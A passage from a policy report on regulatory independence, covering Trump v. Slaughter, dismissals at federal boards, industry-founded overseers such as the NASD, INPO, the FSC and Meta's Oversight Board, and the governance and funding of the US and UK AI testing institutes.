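The majority also questioned whether removal protection makes an agency independent at all, arguing that an agency shielded from the president often becomes more dependent on Congress. This is a fair objection to calling such an agency independent of politics, but when the president and Congress disagree, an agency that answers to both still has more freedom than an agency that answers to only one. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC through its budget and the choice of its chair. The FTC's priorities had changed under each of the last four presidents.

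The ruling ended the FTC commissioners' protection from removal but left the agency's powers under some 80 statutes in place. When the Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually deletes only that rule and keeps the rest of the statute. The president therefore now controls how the FTC uses those powers. Sotomayor called this a "bait and switch". Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known the president would control it.

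Congress can't easily respond by taking the powers back, because the president would probably veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the president can block the bill with the support of just over a third of the members voting in either house. The need for several actors to consent to a change in the law had helped to protect the FTC's independence, but after the Court removed that independence, it began to protect the president's control.

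A founding agreement can therefore change without the consent of most of the parties that made it. The president, whose office was one of those parties, wanted to end the protection, and the Court agreed with him. The House and the Senate, whose consent had been essential in 1914, had no vote on the change.

### Boards without an opposition

Trump targeted many bodies besides the FTC. Piper counted dismissals at 33 full-time federal boards and commissions in *Dismantling Independence*, a paper for the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works on improving government. Members of 17 of the 33 were protected from removal. In just over a year, Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss 20 protected members from 12 of those 17.

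Piper also counted 16 Democrats whom Trump had dismissed or tried to dismiss from the 23 boards with rules on partisan balance. Nine of these boards no longer had any members from the opposition. Over the same period, the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. A limit on the number of members from the president's party doesn't guarantee that the opposition has any members, because the president can leave the other seats empty.

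The Consumer Product Safety Commission changed the most. It had five members, who were protected from removal, and no more than three could come from one party. Trump dismissed its three Democrats in May 2025, and one of the two remaining Republicans later resigned. The acting chairman, Peter Feldman, then ran the commission alone. It kept issuing safety standards and settling cases with companies. It also changed its cost-benefit method in a way that, according to Piper, put a lower value on children's lives.

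The National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, both went several months without enough members to decide cases. Workers couldn't get a ruling from either board during that time, although their legal rights had not changed.

Piper made this count before the Supreme Court's decision, while the removal protections were still in the statutes. Some boards, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, had never had explicit protection. Gorsuch notes that its commissioners had generally been independent in practice. That custom had lasted for decades, but the commission also lost all its opposition members. Neither custom nor the written protections at other boards stopped a president who was willing to challenge them.

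These events partly support Devins and Lewis, who had thought the stakes of the legal fight over independent agencies were "fairly low". Presidents could already steer most commissions once they had a majority. The law firm Weil also says the White House had significant influence over the FTC before *Slaughter*, but adds that removal protection may have given commissioners from the party out of power a voice in the agency's actions. Even when outvoted, a minority commissioner can read the files, publish a dissent and warn Congress. The surveys ended in 2020, before a president had removed minority members on this scale, so they couldn't measure how much that voice mattered.

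Piper's count records who sits on the boards but, apart from a few examples, doesn't show whether the boards' decisions changed. Piper also supports independent boards and wants Congress to defend them, but the number of dismissals and empty seats doesn't depend on that view.

### What a new US regulator can still rely on

Congress probably can't give removal protection to the members of a new commission, including one for AI, if the commission makes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. A clause promising it would still raise the commission's score for formal independence, but would be unlikely to survive a legal challenge.

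Congress could instead protect the body's head from removal but give the body no executive power. The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and suggested that purely investigative work might qualify. An institute with a protected head could perhaps test AI models and report to Congress. It is less clear that the institute could force developers to hand over their models, because the Court treats carrying out a law against private parties as executive power. If the institute needed the developers' consent, it might depend on them even though it was independent of the president.

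Congress could also place an AI regulator inside a department, led by a lower-ranking officer. Earlier court decisions allowed Congress to protect some such officers from dismissal, but according to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* may have called those decisions into question, so the protection might not hold. The President could also still remove the department's head, who could put pressure on the regulator in ways other than dismissal.

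The Congressional Research Service lists further options that don't depend on removal protection. The Senate must still confirm agency leaders and can refuse unsuitable nominees. Congress can impose procedures for making rules and deciding cases, and the Supreme Court has never questioned its general power to do so. Congress can also require a minimum number of members to be present (a quorum), or more than a simple majority of votes.

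Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and needs four votes to act. The president then needs at least one opposition member's support. Dismissing both would leave three members, too few to decide anything. The four-vote rule gives the president a reason to keep someone from the other party, or at least to find a replacement the Senate will accept. But the president can still dismiss that member over how she votes, so the rule does more to keep an opposition member on the commission than to protect her independence.

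The rule works better if developers need the commission's approval before releasing a model, because a president who wants quick releases then has to keep the commission working. If developers can release a model unless the commission objects, a president who wants little regulation can dismiss the two opposition members and leave their seats empty so that the commission can't object.

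## What happened when other industries founded their own overseers?

Industry-founded overseers have often disciplined individual firms, but they have rarely challenged a practice that benefited most of their founders unless someone outside the industry pushed them to. Independence here means independence from the supervised firms, which in most of these cases were also the founders.

| Overseer | Founders | Who controlled it before later reforms | Who pays |
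|---|---|---|---|
| National Association of Securities Dealers (1939) | Securities dealers, under an act of Congress | Member firms, with a guaranteed board majority | Member firms |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (1979) | Nuclear utilities | Utility executives | Utilities |
| Forest Stewardship Council (1993) | Environmental, social and business groups | All three groups, with business in a minority | Mostly the companies seeking certification |
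| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (1994) | The forest industry's trade association | The association | Member companies |
| Oversight Board (2020) | Facebook, now Meta | Board members, within limits set by the company | A trust that the company funds |

### How securities dealers policed themselves

The securities industry has the longest record of the four, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are modelling their planned standards body on its current regulator. In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act to regulate the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares with each other instead of on an exchange. Dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the following year. It wrote rules for its members and punished those who broke them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

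According to a 1996 SEC report, the NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. Local committees of industry representatives decided which firms could join. The NASD's staff needed these committees' approval to bring a disciplinary case, and the committees also decided the outcome.

The NASD's independence was tested on Nasdaq, a stock market it had owned since 1971 and also regulated. Dealers called market makers quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and they profit from the difference, called the spread. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $125 if the spread is an eighth of a dollar and $250 if it is a quarter.

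Nasdaq dealers had an unwritten convention of quoting many stocks only in quarters of a dollar, which kept the spread at 25 cents or more. The SEC found that they quoted about 78 per cent of Nasdaq's domestic stocks priced above $10 in this way. A dealer who offered investors a better price might get phone calls complaining about it, or find that other dealers refused to trade. The convention raised investors' costs, although the Department of Justice found no evidence that all the dealers had expressly agreed to it.

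The NASD knew about the pricing convention for years. At a committee meeting in June 1990, one member called it an "ethic", and the committee left the matter to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive wrote a memo that described the peer pressure and recommended protecting dealers who narrowed their spreads. The NASD's managers received the memo but didn't investigate. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, drew public attention to the missing prices in 1994. The NASD responded with denials and paid for research to discredit the two economists. Its contract with one outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

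The NASD was lax with some firms but not with others. Some smaller firms used an automated system that made market makers trade at their quoted prices, and market makers disliked these firms. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting violations of the system's rules, gave some of the firms special inspections and delayed membership applications from others like them. The SEC took no position on whether the smaller firms had broken any rules, but it found the NASD's enforcement unbalanced. An overseer that answers to an industry may therefore serve the strongest group in it against the rest.

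Enforcement changed after the SEC opened a formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994. The SEC's report gives how many cases the NASD brought each year against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

| Type of case | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Late or inaccurate trade reports | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

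Late reporting was already a problem before 1995. Market makers and other dealers reported at least 3.6 per cent of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09 per cent on the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD had the data to find the violations and the power to punish them, but it seems to have lacked a reason to use either until its supervisor started paying attention.

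The SEC was slow to act, though. An official study in 1963 had found dealers refusing to honour their quotes and keeping spreads wide. Until Congress changed the law in 1975, the SEC could do little about a failing self-regulator except write new rules or end its registration, and ending registration was too drastic for most purposes. Even with more powers, the SEC began its inquiry only after the economists' study, several lawsuits and press reports. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* recalls the newspaper's own investigative series of October 1994, which the SEC's findings largely supported. The SEC admitted that it shared responsibility for preventing what had happened.

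In a settlement announced on 8 August 1996, the SEC censured the NASD, which neither admitted nor denied the findings (SEC, 1996). The NASD had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and moved regulation into a separate subsidiary. It now agreed to stop industry committees from deciding which cases its staff could bring and to let professional hearing officers preside over trials, though industry representatives kept a majority on each hearing panel. The NASD also planned to spend $100 million over about five years on surveillance and staff.

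### The reformed regulator under government supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) replaced the NASD in 2007, when the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The SEC approved the change that July, according to the Heritage Foundation (2017). A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, so it can't withhold its fees in protest and stay in business.

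FINRA's by-laws retain at least part of the 1996 reform. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. FINRA describes a board of 22: 11 public governors, 10 industry governors, and the chief executive. The public governors are half the board, so a vote is tied if the chief executive sides with the industry governors against them.

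Critics also question whether FINRA's public governors are independent of the industry. In its 2017 *FINRA Governance Review*, the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), a group of lawyers who represent investors against their brokers, examined 13 current and recent public governors and reported that six appeared to have conflicts of interest (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). One was co-chief executive of the world's largest hedge fund, and FINRA had reclassified another from industry to public. PIABA's members make their living from claims against brokers, which may influence their view of FINRA. But FINRA's test excludes only people with a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory organisation, so a hedge fund manager might pass it and still share many of the industry's views. The effect of reserving seats for the public therefore depends heavily on how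 narrowly the rule defines the industry.

Member firms have recently been winning concessions from FINRA. On 30 June 2026 FINRA published an outside review of its enforcement programme, and its leaders committed to adopting the reforms, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Enforcement* (2026). The reviewers wanted FINRA to tell firms earlier what it suspected and let them challenge broad demands for documents before a neutral arbiter. National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program* counts 24 recommendations and notes that they would meet many of the firms' longstanding complaints. Some of the recommendations would protect any accused party from unfair treatment, but they would also give well-funded firms more chances to delay a case, as Moe expected procedural concessions to do.

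In a bigger change, FINRA may let industry representatives hold a majority of its board. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a post on the little-known blog Bureaucracy Times, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow this, but the claim needs confirmation from FINRA's own filing. If it is right, the SEC will decide whether to undo the public majority, a safeguard that grew out of the SEC's own investigation. A government supervisor can hold an industry body to a stricter standard only as long as the government wants that standard.

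Congress is considering a bill that would move the powers of FINRA, an industry body, to the SEC, a government agency. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, an executive at a financial technology firm says that many in the industry would welcome this because the SEC has fewer rules. The SEC also lost hundreds of employees in 2025 and might struggle to take over the thousands of examinations that FINRA conducts each year. The move could therefore reduce oversight, even though the SEC is more independent of the firms on paper.

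### Nuclear utilities that feared each other's accidents

Nuclear utilities in the United States had a stronger reason than securities dealers to want strict oversight of their peers. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 damaged public trust in every American reactor, including those with good safety records. Another accident anywhere could have led the government to close them all. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

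The political scientist Joseph Rees named his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), after this shared danger. A careless reactor operator threatened the whole industry, whereas a Nasdaq dealer who overcharged investors didn't threaten other dealers' profits, which the convention protected. In the earlier example of three companies that set testing levels together, a risk like this would raise the level that all three wanted, so their overseer could be strict without losing their support.

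The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that the utilities govern and pay for. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades confidential but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a poor grade embarrasses a company in front of its peers. The grades can also affect what a utility pays the industry's mutual insurer. A utility could in theory leave INPO, but it would have to explain why to its insurer and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator.

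INPO's best-known test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a severe assessment of the company's management that reached the board of directors, and the company's two most senior executives left in early 1988.

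INPO helped to remove the head of a member company, which few trade bodies do, and this showed real independence from one of its founders. But the removal came after INPO's private criticism hadn't been enough and the NRC had issued its order. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended partly on the threat of government action. A utility that ignored INPO's advice could expect much harsher scrutiny from the NRC.

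Safety at American reactors improved considerably in the 1980s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. INPO's confidential grades make the question harder to answer. Confidentiality may encourage plant staff to speak openly to inspectors, but it also prevents the public from checking whether INPO was too lenient.

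### Two ways to certify a forest

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) allow a closer comparison, because they began about a year apart and certify similar products. Environmental groups, timber businesses and representatives of workers and indigenous peoples founded the FSC in 1993, after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit. The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade body, launched the SFI in 1994.

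The first rules of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) and the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) reflected who had founded each body. Businesses started with a quarter of the votes in the FSC's general assembly, and environmental and social members shared the rest. In 1996 the FSC gave each of the three groups a third. Businesses could not write the standards alone under either arrangement. The American Forest & Paper Association, an industry trade group, wrote the SFI's standards and made compliance a condition of membership in the association. At first, companies reported on their own performance.

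Competition then made the two more alike. *Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) describes how environmental campaigners pressed large retailers to prefer FSC timber. The SFI responded by adding outside audits and bringing in people from outside the industry, and it became a separate non-profit organisation in 2007. The FSC also had to make its system easier for landowners to use, since it needed them to volunteer. An industry's overseer may become stricter because a rival founded through negotiation exists, so comparing the two bodies today would understate the effect of the FSC's founding.

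The FSC has acted against one of its own member businesses. In 2011 Greenpeace, then an FSC member, filed a complaint about the Danzer Group, a timber company whose subsidiary was linked to violence against villagers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The FSC cut ties with Danzer in 2013 and restored them, under conditions, the following year. A body made up only of timber companies would have been less likely to have a member willing to file such a complaint.

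The founders of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) had competing interests, but that did not make it as strict as its environmental members wanted. Greenpeace International left in 2018, arguing that the FSC no longer protected forests consistently. Part of the problem may be how the FSC checks compliance. Environmental groups helped write the rules, but forest owners choose and pay the private firms that certify their forests, and a firm that is too demanding may lose the client to a competitor.

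The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) relies on similar arrangements for its audits, and critics have found little sign that its auditors are independent. In 2010 the campaign group ForestEthics reviewed several hundred SFI audits and said they recorded almost no major problems with clear-cutting or soil erosion. However, ForestEthics favoured the rival Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), and a clean audit may mean only that a company followed a weak standard. Without independent measurements in the same forests, nobody can tell whether the auditors were lenient or the companies were complying.

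### The company that founded its own court

Facebook created its Oversight Board without needing anyone's agreement. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg proposed an independent body to review the company's decisions about which posts to remove. The company consulted widely before publishing a charter in 2019. Facebook selected the board's first four co-chairs, then chose the other early members with them. The board began taking cases in October 2020.

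The company funded it through a trust, giving $130 million at first and another $150 million in 2022. The company can't take back money it has already given, so an executive who dislikes a ruling can't immediately stop the members' pay. Trustees manage the funds and can remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how the member decided a case.

The trust can't guarantee further funding. If it holds $120 million and the board spends $40 million a year, the money will last three years. Board members can act freely early on, but they may become more cautious later because they know they will need the company's goodwill before the money runs out. A permanent endowment would remove this pressure, though the company would have to give much more at the start.

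Meta also decides what the board can do. It must restore or remove a post when the board tells it to, unless that would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on general policy. It decides which parts of its business the board can review, and it holds the information the board needs. Meta, the trustees and the board must all agree to change the charter, so Meta can't weaken the main protections alone, but it can refuse to extend them.

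The board's best-known case began in January 2021, when Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol and then asked the board to review the decision. The board upheld the suspension but criticised the company for inventing a penalty that was not in its rules, and gave it six months to choose a proper one. Facebook then limited the suspension to two years. However, it had refused to answer seven of the board's 46 questions, including some about how its own design choices might have amplified Trump's posts.

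In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without first asking its Oversight Board. In April the board objected that Meta had acted hastily and called on the company to assess the effects on human rights, but the board had no power to reverse the changes.

The Oversight Board is fairly independent of its founder, Meta, when it decides about individual posts, and it has often overruled the company on them. These rulings cost Meta little, because restoring one post doesn't affect its revenue. The board is much less independent where Meta has most at stake, because the company kept those decisions for itself.

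### What happened when auditors no longer depended on their clients

The cases so far can't show how much difference payment makes, because the overseers differ in many other ways. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat comes closer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

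Since 1996, certain polluting factories in Gujarat had been required to have an annual environmental audit and submit the results to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The trial covered 473 of them and ran for two years. About half kept the existing system, and the researchers randomly selected the others for a new one with four main changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
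- Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements, at randomly chosen factories.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a common air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

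Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at the factories in the new system, so the reform is unlikely to have worked only by attracting more honest auditors. The same auditors seem to have behaved differently because their incentives had changed.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. Truthful reports apparently mattered to factory owners, who had reason to fear that the regulator would punish serious violations. Better auditing might have achieved much less under a regulator that ignored the results.

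The trial doesn't show which change made auditors more honest, because every factory in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. The fixed fee was also higher than auditors usually earned. Auditors may have told the truth because factories no longer paid them, or because they expected to be caught lying. The accuracy bonus began only in the second year, which helps to separate its effect from the others, but a comparison between years could also reflect anything else that changed. Testing each part separately would have needed several more groups of factories.

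The audit scheme was not refounded, and the pollution limits and the regulator stayed the same throughout. Auditors became more independent of the firms without a new agreement on who controlled the system. A poorly designed overseer may therefore be easier to repair than its founding suggests, if someone has the power to change how it hires and pays.

### Are these cases typical?

Most industries don't leave all their oversight to a body of their own. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for auditing risky products or companies, eight American and one European, including those for aircraft, medical devices, company accounts, radio equipment, online platforms and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were serious or poorly understood, the information was sensitive, and a few large firms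 dominated the market.

The longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), gives each industry's average score on up to seven such conditions, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Industry | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 |
| Aviation | 2.43 |
| Medical devices and software | 2.29 |
| Large online platforms | 2.00 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 |
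| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 |
| Securities ratings | 1.50 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 |

In the industries near the bottom of the comparison, private parties do most of the checking under public oversight. The securities industry's use of a self-regulatory organisation fits this pattern, although the finance case in the comparison concerns credit ratings, not brokers. INPO looks more unusual because, in nuclear cybersecurity, government officials judge the audits and collect much of the evidence themselves. INPO's record therefore comes from an industry that already had strong public inspection, and expecting the same results from a private body working alone would be risky.

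The comparison has no case like the FSC or the Oversight Board. Its European case concerns legally required audits of large online platforms, whereas Meta set up the Oversight Board voluntarily.

Some of the measurements are crude. Stein and colleagues judged public concern about an industry by the number of news search results, and the rarity of auditors' skills by average salaries. They also say they did not measure whether any of the systems worked. Governments may do more auditing in dangerous industries because it is more effective there, or because voters demand it after accidents.

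The scores for AI range from slightly above securities ratings to higher than any other industry, so they don't show which system AI should copy. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies should take part directly in tests that involve critical risks or deep access to a model, while private auditors could check company governance under public supervision. They estimate that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of public employees for this. They describe the figure, which is based partly on scaling up from the revenue and staffing of other industries, as a rough first approximation.

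Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, surveyed mostly American audit systems and found similar variety. Public agencies inspect nursing homes, while private testers check children's toys, and whether the audited company pays usually depends on whether the auditor is public or private. Every system gave auditors some way to get confidential information, but outside auditors of AI products have struggled to get access.

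### What made overseers more independent

Differences in what the founders wanted had the clearest effect on standards. Timber companies could not write the FSC's rules alone, and the SFI became stricter when buyers could choose a competitor. The example of the nuclear utilities suggests that founders from a single industry can also support strict rules, but only when each stands to lose from another's carelessness. Securities dealers had no such fear, and their overseer protected a convention that cost investors money.

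Good standards still need someone to enforce them against unwilling firms. The NASD brought more cases against large firms after the SEC began asking questions, and Philadelphia Electric changed its management after the NRC closed its plant. In both cases the government could impose a penalty that the industry's own body couldn't or wouldn't. No government agency supervised Meta's Oversight Board in this way, so nobody could make Meta follow the board's policy advice. Having the power to act doesn't guarantee that a government agency will use it promptly, as the SEC's slow response to Nasdaq shows.

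Payment matters most when someone has to report bad news. FINRA's members can't withhold their fees and keep trading, and Meta can't reclaim money from the trust, but a forest owner can replace a demanding certifier. The only randomised evidence that changing payment arrangements makes reports more truthful comes from Gujarat, where repeat measurements may explain part of the effect. Until someone tests the parts of the Gujarat reform separately, a body that wants the same result would be safest copying all of them, including the random checks.

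## How independent are the AI institutes that governments set up by executive decision?

The American and British AI institutes have almost no formal protection from the politicians who oversee them. A new American administration changed its institute's name and priorities within months, while a new British government kept its institute and later gave it more money. Neither institute can force AI companies to hand over their models, so both also depend on the cooperation of the firms whose products they test.

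Both governments founded their institutes in November 2023 without legislation, so both institutes test the prediction that a founder that acts alone keeps control and passes it on to its successor. The four checks on AI bodies give similar results for both.

| Check | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the head | The Commerce Department, with the White House able to insist on a removal | The ministry that houses the institute |
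| Who pays | Congress, about $10 million a year | The government, about £66 million a year |
| Who can change or abolish it | The president or the commerce secretary | Ministers |
| Whose consent it needs to test unreleased models | The developers | The developers |

On Gilardi's index, the head of either institute would score about as low as the hypothetical minister's appointee, and both institutes would score zero on powers.

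### How the American institute changed

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at a British summit on AI safety and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. More than 280 organisations had joined the institute's consortium by December 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. These members could advise the institute, but the administration alone founded it.

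By de Figueiredo's reasoning, the administration had a good reason to protect the institute, because a presidential election was only a year away. But only an act of Congress could have bound the next president, and Republicans controlled the House. The administration could either create the institute immediately and leave it vulnerable, or ask House Republicans to agree to a law that would better protect it.

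The next administration didn't need anyone's agreement to change the institute either. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "under the direction of President Trump", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards.

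Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the institute as continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

MacKenzie was right that much survived. CAISI stayed inside NIST, as NIST (2025) confirmed, and continued to test models under voluntary agreements. It has since signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). But officials had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

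The mandate supports Carvao's view. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the body now concentrates on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden flaws in the systems of America's adversaries, acts as the industry's main contact in government and helps to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. These tasks can conflict, because publishing evidence of a serious danger in an American model would give foreign regulators a reason to restrict it.

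The administration gave the body its third name, CAISSI, in autumn 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

### Who runs it, and what it publishes

In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director of CAISI and removed him within days. The White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. A past job at a supervised company is a reasonable concern, but the White House may have objected to Anthropic more than to industry ties in general. Trump had earlier chosen two technology investors, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, to lead AI policy. Whatever the motive, the White House could remove the director almost immediately.

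His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who said the appointment was interim from the outset, so Fall's departure is weak evidence of political pressure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent head in November, and other staff had left, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

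In the story, two unnamed former officials also describe a recent request that the body's staff report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others expect the arrangement to bring the body more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president interested in an agency's work has more reason to fund it and to interfere with it.

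CAISI still publishes some work, although ABC News reports that it has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped appearing. NIST has since issued guidance under the CAISI name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. It also lists 2026 assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

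Publishing findings about Chinese models but not American ones would suit both the president and American companies, though there is also a more innocent explanation. The two Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and American officials could test them without permission. To test an unreleased American model, officials need the developer's cooperation, and the developer may want a say in what they publish.

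An executive order in June 2026 left this dependence on developers' cooperation in place. It asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review but doesn't require testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). White House officials arranged to meet leaders of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August to persuade them to take part, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. Voluntary review may also mislead officials about the industry. If the two developers with the weakest safeguards out of ten decline, officials will see only the other eight and probably conclude that the industry is safer than it is.

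Lack of money makes it harder for officials to check what developers tell them. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, an American think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI could use more resources and that suitable experts can easily earn more in the private sector. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so industry doesn't seem to have caused the shortage.

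### Did the institute need Congress?

One objection to the American institute is that it lacked legitimacy from the start. Congress never decided whether the government should test AI models, who should do it or what limits they should observe. On this view, the Trump administration did nothing improper in 2025, because it only changed an arrangement that the previous administration had made without Congress.

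Supporters can reply that there was no time to wait for a law. A House committee first approved the current bill to establish the body in law in June 2026, more than two and a half years after the founding. If the Biden administration had waited for Congress, the government might still have no testing unit. The institute also needed less legal authority than a regulator, because companies could refuse to work with it. Congress has funded it for three years, which implies some consent, although members vote on large spending bills and rarely on a single unit.

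Speed is a good reason to start an institute by executive decision, but a weaker reason to leave it without a statute. Once the institute exists, a law may seem less urgent, but until one passes, the institute's staff remain vulnerable to changes by each new administration.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will deal with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*.

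The Super Intelligence Force's documented tasks are to coordinate and advise. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the federal government should play. It will also study how the government learns of AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Nothing announced so far gives the force the power to demand access to a model or stop a release.

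The Force could still affect how other agencies use their powers. In October the Justice Department set up its own AI task force, which is its main contact with the Force. Prosecutors may have to notify the department's task force before they open an AI investigation or seek charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The White House could use this channel to influence decisions about particular companies, although there is no evidence that it has.

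The Force has no independence from its founder. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists its other named members as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. The president can dismiss all four at will, including Ferguson, whose removal protection ended with *Trump v. Slaughter*. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm.

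This would matter little if the Force only helped departments work together, since nobody expects a president's coordinating group to be neutral. But in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the longer version of the Associated Press story, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argues that the appointments treat model safety as a matter of national security, which favours executive discretion and secrecy. If officials keep test results secret, outsiders can't tell whether politicians or companies influenced them.

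### The British institute and its missing law

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. Labour won the July 2024 election, kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Andy Burnham has since replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister, so the institute has outlasted a change of governing party and a change of leader.

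It has also become much richer than its American counterpart. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and is the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of its current budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money lets the institute hire people who can check developers' claims for themselves, but it doesn't protect the institute from ministers, who could give it less next time.

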